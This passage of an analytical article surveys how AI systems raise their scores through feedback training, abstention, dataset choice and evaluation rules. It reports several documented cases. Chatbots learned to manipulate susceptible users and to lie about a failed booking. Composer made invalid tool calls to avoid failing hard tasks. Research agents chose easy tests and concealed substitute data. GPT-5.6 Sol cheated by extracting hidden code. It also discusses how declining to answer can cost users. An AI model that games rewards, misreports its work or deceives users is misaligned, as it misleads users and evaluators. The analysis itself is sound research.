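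Hashimoto and colleagues propose training on the worst-case mixture of users instead of the current one, which in practice gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors. The developer doesn't need to know which group each user belongs to. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training usually began to fail one of them badly after about 300 rounds, while this method kept its accuracy at about 80%. However, mislabelled or malicious data also produces large errors, so it gets extra weight too.

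The researchers tested the idea on people with a program that suggests the next word as they type. Paid online workers retyped tweets written in African-American English or standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the program. From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated that the new training method would raise retention for the African-American English tweets from 70% to 85% and slightly lower it for the others. Each worker typed only ten assigned tweets, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from the workers' answers, so the study doesn't show how many people would really have left.

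### Treating susceptible users differently

A chatbot can keep all its users and still raise its score by treating some of them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated it highly for sound advice, but a minority did so for encouraging them to give in. The background text for the minority implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

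Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. If it had to treat everyone alike, the other 98% would outweigh them. But a model that can tell the groups apart gains from the minority without losing from the majority, so the size of the minority matters much less. The model learned to do this even when the text did not describe those users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

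Coverage doesn't fall in this case, and the harm is hard to see in the average. When 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 users would include about 20 of them. The model trained with this mix of users scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Ratings fell when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Like the clinic that persuades a severely ill patient to go elsewhere, it avoided a request that would probably have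 ended in a low rating.

These results depend on how the researchers wrote the simulated users. The researchers ran no trials with real users, which they argue would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The experiments show that training can produce targeting if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Companies have since published results from training on live feedback. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns from users' reactions to its own recommendations. In one live test, this training raised watch time by 0.61% and time spent in the app by 0.30%. The feedback loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulation exists in real services, but these averages don't show whether the recommender changed its audience. To test that, an operator could randomly assign new users to two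 versions of the recommender and follow everyone, including those who quit.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. In a randomised test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Among the most common uses, the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. That version's score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%.

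This version also tended to end conversations unnecessarily. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often give hearts when a conversation is ending. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At that rate, the extra farewells would add only about 2% to the number of hearts, so most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone. The uneven gains show that emotional uses responded most to the training, but not that the chatbot had learned to recognise susceptible people.

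The developers of another production chatbot decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct training reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) explains that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A program can therefore predict ratings well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the quality of the answer. A chatbot trained on those predictions could then raise its reward by steering people towards the kinds of conversation that get generous ratings. The developers used the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers in rejection sampling.

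OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The small number of users who tested it had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of release. OpenAI's early view was that several changes together caused the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery people later regret, but measuring satisfaction only among current users would leave out those who gave up on the product.

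Real users sometimes reward potentially harmful answers, as the experiments by Williams and colleagues assumed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

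This doesn't show that Claude treated vulnerable people differently to win their approval. Such conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. The assistant may have changed, people may have come to trust it more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Composer, a programming model in the code editor Cursor, provides more direct evidence of a deployed model avoiding hard tasks. Cursor trains Composer on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The model reads files and runs programs using commands called tool calls. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which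 kept those failures out of its training reward.

Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the discarding rule could have produced it without any plan. When a valid attempt failed, training made similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, other responses became more likely, including invalid calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

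Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses in which it edited code fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure, because asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request is often better than guessing.

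## Systems that may decline to answer

Composer put off risky edits by asking the user a question, a behavior Cursor had not planned. Many developers deliberately let a system decline to answer, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Researchers use the term *abstention* both for refusing to answer an input and for handing it to someone else.

### Answering only above a threshold

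In *selective prediction*, a model produces an answer and a confidence, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system issues the answer if the confidence reaches a threshold that its designers have set, and otherwise abstains. If c is the confidence and τ the threshold,

coverage = P(c ≥ τ)

accuracy on answered inputs = P(answer is right | c ≥ τ)

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It answers 95% of the 700 easy ones and 40% of the 300 hard ones correctly, and its confidence is always lower on the hard ones. The table shows what happens as the designers raise the confidence threshold for answering.

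| Questions declined | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 785 | 215 | 78.5% |
| 200 hard ones | 80% | 705 | 95 | 88.1% |
| All 300 hard ones | 70% | 665 | 35 | 95.0% |

A model that declines the hardest questions improves its score without getting any better, as does a surgeon who refuses his riskiest patients. Each time it does this, the model also gives fewer right answers.

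The *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage. Here the error rate falls from 21.5% at full coverage to 5% at 70% coverage, then stays level as coverage drops further because the model can't distinguish one easy question from another. Two systems are comparable only at the same coverage or over the whole curve. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compares systems by the area under the curve, which stops a developer from reporting only the threshold that makes its system look best.

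The shape of the curve depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, as well as on how accurate its answers are. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, declining 200 questions would leave the error rate at 21.5%. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared confidence scores based on how likely the model's answer was with scores from asking the same model to check its answer. On one set of science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 80% of the questions had an error rate of 36.9% with the first method and 27.1% with the second. With the error rate limited to 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions with the first method and 46.3% with the second. On another set of questions, self-checking had a much smaller advantage over the first method, and a different likelihood measure did better than self-checking.

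### What a refusal costs

Whether declining 200 questions is an improvement depends on the cost of a wrong answer, w, and the cost of no answer, d. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, so the system should decline if

p < 1 − d/w

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this trade-off between errors and refusals to Chow's work in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs £10 and a refusal costs £5. The system should then decline any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right, and declining the 200 hard questions reduces the total cost from £2,150 to £1,950. If a refusal costs £8 instead, declining the same questions raises the total from £2,150 to £2,550, although accuracy on answered questions is 88.1% in both cases.

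The effect of declining to answer depends on what happens to the question next. If the system passes the 200 questions to staff who get 90% of them right, users receive 885 right answers, 100 more than if the model had answered everything. If nobody picks the questions up, users receive 705. To learn whether its chatbot passes on the right requests, a customer-service department therefore has to follow those requests to the end and count the time customers spend waiting for a person.

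### Groups that get worse answers

An abstaining system can become more accurate on average but less accurate for some of the people it serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may have gone unnoticed.

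As the models declined more inputs, average accuracy rose in all five collections. In one, where the models identified hair colour and the misleading clue was the person's gender, accuracy in the worst-served group fell steadily. In three others, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only half the inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

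Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every input with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's inputs with a margin below m, the accuracy on what remains is

A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)]

For example, suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 but different averages, and the threshold is 1.

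| Average margin | Accuracy if the model answers everything | Share of inputs answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 33% | 35% |

Abstention widens the gap between the first two groups from 26 to 31 percentage points, though with other averages the gap can narrow. It makes answers about the third group less accurate, because the model is more often confidently wrong than confidently right about that group. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, a higher threshold raises a group's accuracy if the model was initially right more than half the time, and lowers it if the model was right less than half the time.

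They reduced the problem by training models to minimise the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group at similar rates, though small gaps remained in two of the collections. This method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, unlike the one Hashimoto and colleagues proposed for services that lose users.

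### Groups that get fewer answers

A group can also receive accurate answers but too few of them. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models from three companies 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to pick the user's intention from 59 options and give each option a probability. Under the one rule applied throughout, the system handles a request automatically if the top probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes it to a person.

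One request asked for the time. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer. Across all requests, the system would have handled 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The models were also less accurate in most other languages, which would justify some of the difference. To allow for this, Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model classified correctly in both English and the other language. The system still handled the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

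The error rate among the automatic answers was at most 8.2% in any language, so someone who checked only those answers would see little wrong. The languages differed in how often the system passed a request to a person even though the model had chosen the right option. For gpt-6-luna, this happened with 32% of all Swahili requests and 22% of English ones.

Designers might try to correct this by setting a separate threshold for each language to equalize error rates, but coverage can still differ. When Yao and colleagues set the thresholds for a 5% error rate, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. A model has to decline more requests to reach the same error rate in a language where it is less accurate or where its confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in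 Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for capping the error rate in every group. It acknowledges that groups with high error rates will receive fewer answers under this method and recommends monitoring how many each group gets.

Translating the requests into English beforehand reduced the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about one point. The study used prepared requests, and nobody answered the ones the system declined to answer. It therefore shows who would have to wait for a person, but not whether that person would serve them better or worse than the model.

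### Photographs that a screening programme can't use

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening programmes photograph it to find the damage before it causes blindness. Some photographs are too dark or blurred to grade. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* tested a deep-learning program on 19,408 photographs of 4,852 people, and 20.9% of the photographs were ungradable. The share of people without a usable photograph may have been lower, because each person had about four.

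Suppose 1,000 people come to a hypothetical screening programme and 100 have the disease. The system accepts photographs of 800 people, 70 of whom have the disease, and detects 63 of them. Its developers can truthfully report that it finds 90% of cases in gradable images. But if nobody examines the other 200 people, the programme finds only 63% of all cases. If an eye doctor examines those 200 and finds all 30 cases among them, the programme finds 93%.

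People with ungradable photographs may also differ from the rest. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* examined a national screening programme, not an AI system, but any system that grades photographs faces the same difficulty. Staff use a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, to examine people without usable photographs, but until recently they did not routinely enter the results in the central database. As a result, 7.6% of the people screened had an ungradable photograph and no slit-lamp result on record. This group was 72 on average, older than the people with successful photographs.

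The researchers followed 3,567 people whose photographs were ungradable at their first screening. At the next screening, 61.6% had no damage, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had ungradable photographs. About 14% of those with a usable second result had damage, though some of it may have developed between screenings. Leaving people with ungradable photographs out of an average, or assuming they are healthy, would hide real cases.

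A system that rejects photographs can also increase coverage if it does so while the person is still there to be photographed again. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model for house-to-house screening in India, where workers used a handheld camera without dilating people's pupils. The model could prompt the worker to take another picture. Its judgments about which images were usable matched ophthalmologists' judgments roughly as well as two ophthalmologists' matched each other. Agreement between the two ophthalmologists was only moderate (0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the number of rejected images depends partly on who sets the standard.

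### Scores that reward guessing

Refusing hard questions doesn't help if the score counts every question and gives nothing for a refusal. A model then does best by answering everything, even when it is unlikely to be right. In the earlier example, the version that answers all 1,000 questions scores 78.5% on this measure and the version that declines 200 scores 70.5%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading answers only as right or wrong helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They compare a model to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank earns no marks. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit for it, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

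OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Which model looks better depends on the score used. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy on answered questions | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
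| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on the usual measure, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It scores clearly lower on the other two, accuracy on answered questions and right minus wrong answers. But a model could score 100% on answered questions by answering one easy question and refusing the rest, and a model that refused everything would score higher than both of these models on right minus wrong.

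A penalty for wrong answers can make refusal worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

Answering therefore has a higher expected score than refusing when confidence is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. This is the same cost rule, with refusals scored as zero.

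*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested whether ordinary accuracy scoring discourages developers from making models more cautious. Four leading models from late 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered all four models' accuracy, by 3 to 13 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same change raised every model's score, so a developer using that penalty would adopt a change that one ranking models by accuracy would reject.

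When the instructions stated the scoring rule, consistency checking improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero did not come from abstaining, because the models had to pick the better of the two answers instead. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to refuse every question, even though the instructions stated the penalty.

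### Training that makes models answer the unanswerable

Other studies show that training on right answers can make models less willing to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals by more than 80% on mathematics problems that were unanswerable because they were ambiguous or left out information. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

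*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions of many kinds, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of that training. They often made up the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions and again found the reasoning models worse at abstaining.

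Kalai's argument predicts this, since a model in such training gets no reward for abstaining. It may also happen because nearly every problem in ordinary training has an answer, so a model rarely sees one it should decline to answer. Adding unanswerable problems doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model can learn to abstain from them only if it is rewarded for doing so.

Refusing an unanswerable question is different from avoiding a hard one. The dog's owner is better off if the model asks for the dog's weight, but the user of a mathematics program is worse off if it declines a difficult problem it could have solved.

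### Refusal learned under reward

Designers can change a confidence threshold without retraining the model, and can look up the answers the system withheld. A model that learns through rewards when to say "I don't know" has no such threshold to adjust. Its designers choose the rewards, and training determines which questions it declines.

A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this implicitly sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. But a trained model may not apply such a threshold to each question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for refusing multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of −0.5, the 2-billion-parameter model Granite answered every question and got 49.1% right. At −0.25, it refused 7% of the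 questions but got only 50% of the rest right, so its refusals were barely targeted at questions it would have got wrong. At 0.3, it refused every question.

Another model, Qwen-3-4B, was more selective. At a reward of 0.3, it refused 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell by about 22 percentage points, from 32.5% to 10.3% of the total. Up to 19 points of the refusals may therefore have replaced right answers. The same training did not reduce wrong answers to open-ended questions, because the model initially said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

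A model can also learn to refuse before it has learned to answer correctly. Suppose a model early in training gets 30% of its answers right. Under the common scheme, answering earns −0.4 on average and refusing earns 0, so training pushes it towards refusing. Once it refuses on every attempt at a problem, it learns nothing more from that problem, just as it learns nothing from one it always gets wrong. *KARL* (2026) reports such a collapse in experiments and describes it as irreversible. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account and presents it as a caveat to Kalai's proposal. A penalty that makes sense for grading a finished model may therefore prevent improvement if it is used during training.

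A model can be rewarded for abstaining without learning to refuse every question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Refusing every question would have earned the maximum reward, but the training also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which included many right answers. The researchers then tested the model once with abstention allowed and once with an answer required. It had mostly abstained on questions that it got wrong when it had to answer.

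## Choosing the test: AI research agents and benchmark scores

When a model declines a question, the refusal is on record and anyone can count it. Hard cases are easier to leave out unnoticed when whoever reports a score also chooses what the test contains. AI research agents often do both. These programs use language models to propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, and write a paper about the results. Like human researchers, they may choose which datasets to try their method on. Outside evaluators and the companies that develop models also choose which tasks and attempts to count.

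### Twenty datasets with disguised names

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests how two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose their datasets. An agent might pick a familiar dataset just because it is popular, so the researchers invented a new task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is acceptable. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

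The researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each differed from the one before in only one way, with a more complicated rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They replaced the datasets' names with random five-letter codes and shuffled the list for every run. Next to each code they gave an earlier best score, which was higher for the easier datasets. The agent had to choose four datasets and justify its choice. In a second condition, they left out the earlier scores.

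The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research plans in each condition, and the researchers did not carry them out. Only 308 of the plans written without the earlier scores and 350 of those written with them named their datasets. The table shows the distribution of choices in those plans.

| Difficulty of dataset | Earlier scores left out | Earlier scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tier | 18.0% | 47.1% |
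| Second tier | 17.9% | 16.4% |
| Third tier | 22.6% | 11.5% |
| Fourth tier | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Hardest tier | 23.3% | 15.9% |

A shift of this size could change a published result considerably. Suppose a method is right 95% of the time in the easiest tier and 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in the progressively harder tiers (invented figures). Its average accuracy would be 78% with the choices in the first column and about 85% with those in the second.

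Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. It chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. An agent choosing at random would do that about once in 4,845 tries. Without the earlier scores, the figure was still 79.6%. The researchers had shuffled the list, so this habit did not make the tests easier, but it would if the easy datasets were listed first.

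### Why the agent may have preferred easy datasets

Luo and colleagues interpret The AI Scientist v2's choices as a bias towards easier datasets. The earlier scores clearly caused the shift, since nothing else differed between the two conditions. Without the scores, the agent could not identify the easy datasets and would have spread its choices evenly whatever its bias, so the even spread in the first column isn't evidence of good judgement.

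The agent may have taken a high earlier score as a sign of quality. In published research, a dataset with high scores has often been used by many people, who have found its faults. The agent also chose its datasets before running any experiments, so it could not have been picking the ones on which its own method had worked best. It chose from the hardest tier more often than from the two tiers below, which is odd if it was simply avoiding difficulty.

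Under its instructions, the agent had to explain how its choice fitted its "algorithm's strengths", which almost encouraged it to choose favourable tests. But it also had to show an improvement on the earlier scores. A new method can improve on an earlier score of 95% by at most 5 points, but on a score of 60% by up to 40. An agent trying to show the largest possible improvement would therefore choose hard datasets. Easy ones would make its results look better only if readers looked at the accuracy by itself.

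The stated aim was a method that works across all kinds of rules, symbols and row lengths. Taking nearly half the datasets from the easiest tier is a poor test of that, whatever the reason. But the experiment does not show that training taught the agent to choose easy tests, because Luo and colleagues did not compare models before and after training, or reward the agent for some choices and not others.

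The summary of Kasirzadeh's talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* goes further than the paper, saying that both systems "peek at test data" and "cherry-pick easy benchmarks". The paper supports the claim about easy benchmarks for only one system. It found that neither system looked at the test data during training, although both used test results when deciding which experiment to pursue.

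### Substitute data and the best of several runs

To check whether agents were training on the test data, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the agents. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had not seen the test labels, but the researchers found that in these runs and one other, it had used a sample of the data or generated its own. Its papers sometimes did not mention this.

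Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. One run used a subset of the data and scored 71%, one point above the 70% limit, which could easily be chance. The other used synthetic data and scored only 66%. In its logs, the agent gave speed as the reason. Luo and colleagues suspect that The AI Scientist v2's internal feedback favours quick routes to a high score, but they did not test this.

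They also checked whether the agents reported only the more flattering of two equally valid measures of accuracy, and found no evidence of this. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory always reported only that one, whether or not it was the more favourable. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both or replaced them with measures of its own.

The agents did select among finished experiments. Machine learning researchers normally fit a method to training data, use separate validation data to choose between versions, and use test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst on all three datasets. Then they inverted the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each agent chose the most promising experiment 200 times with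 the true results and 200 times with the inverted ones.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, true results | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, true results | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the agents had ignored the test results, inverting them would have made no difference. Choosing by test results inflates the published score because it selects partly for luck. Suppose five methods would each be right 80% of the time in the long run, and an agent tries them on 1,000 test questions. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the methods' luck is independent, the best of the five will score about 81.5% on average, and the best of 100 about 83.2%. A reader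 who sees only the winning score can't tell how many runs were left out of the paper, just as someone who sees only a surgeon's results can't tell how many patients the surgeon turned away.

This experiment shows what the agents pay attention to, but not how much they inflate real results. Validation and test results normally agree, so it usually matters little which an agent uses. The design of the systems is also at fault, because the developers gave the selection step access to the test results.

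### Whether a reader could tell

Luo and colleagues used another language model to detect four flaws in the agents' projects: unsuitable datasets, training on test data, misused measures and selection by test results. For each flaw, they prepared 200 projects, half of which contained it. They planted the flaws that were rare or absent. The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. For unsuitable datasets, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.5%.

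The checker still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, and this matters more when flaws are less common than in the experiment. If 100 of 1,000 papers were flawed, a checker with these error rates would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would be flawed, so the checker could only be used to choose papers for closer inspection.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave three leading newer agents research tasks from 13 fields of computer science. It also found a gap between the papers and the work behind them, including fabricated results. According to a review of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. Reviewers who could also see the underlying files found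 this score too generous.

### Research agents in 2026

The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model that is now several generations old. Studies of newer agents have not offered them the same choice between ranked datasets, but they provide evidence about selective reporting. The closest parallel is InnovationEval, a test of research agents that Owen published in October 2026. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. Little of their claimed improvement remained after a correction for selection beyond what the rules allowed.

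Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied another test, in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems. An automated judge passed 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The researchers checked 256 numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A number from the wrong run may be a better run's result, or it may be a clerical error. In a sample of 30 papers, a second judge passed twice as many as the first, so the pass rate also depends on the judge.

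Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide evidence that agents can choose poor tests without aiming to flatter their results. They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated. They used these tests to reject their own ideas, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Poor judgement explains these choices better than a wish for a high score, though two projects are too few to support a general conclusion.

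Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a developer can choose which results to report after an agent has finished. Because papers are cheap to generate, a developer could submit many to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The developers of The AI Scientist v2 avoided this ambiguity by disclosing that they had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

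Picking the best of many runs can also favour runs that broke the rules. In a comparison of programming agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that such runs produced a disproportionate share of the highest scores. It therefore recommends auditing runs before ranking them.

### Counting the runs in which a model cheated

An evaluator must decide what to do with runs in which a model broke the rules. The non-profit research group METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon* from programming tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

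METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
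|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can produce different time horizons, depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If the evaluator discards those four runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is 16 hours. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours.

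Let c be the share of runs in which the model cheats, q its success rate in the others, and h the chance that it would have succeeded honestly in the runs where it cheated. Its honest success rate is then

(1 − c)q + ch

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that h is 0, and counting them as successes assumes that h is 1. Discarding them assumes that h equals q, meaning the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. If the model cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, h is lower than q, and discarding the runs removes likely failures, as a doctor does by exempting patients who have missed their targets. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, it might have solved many of those tasks honestly, and counting the runs as failures underestimates its ability.

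METR usually counts cheating as failure. It considered none of the three results a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. Discarding runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

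The choice of rule also affects how models compare. METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol is below that under the strict rule and far above it under the other two. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

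### Tasks that a developer leaves out

Developers sometimes report a score on only part of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real bug reports for open-source software. A model changes the code, and tests hidden from the model check whether the change works. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran only 477 problems for its models o3 and o4-mini, citing "infrastructure challenges". Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, reports in its guide *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

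The missing 23 problems can change the score by at most 4.6 percentage points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives 74.9% as the best score around August 2025, without naming the model. If that score came from 477 problems, the model solved about 357 of them.

| Assumption about the 23 missing problems | Score on all 500 |
|---|---|
| The model fails all of them | 71.5% |
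| It solves them at the same rate as the others | 74.9% |
| It solves all of them | 76.1% |

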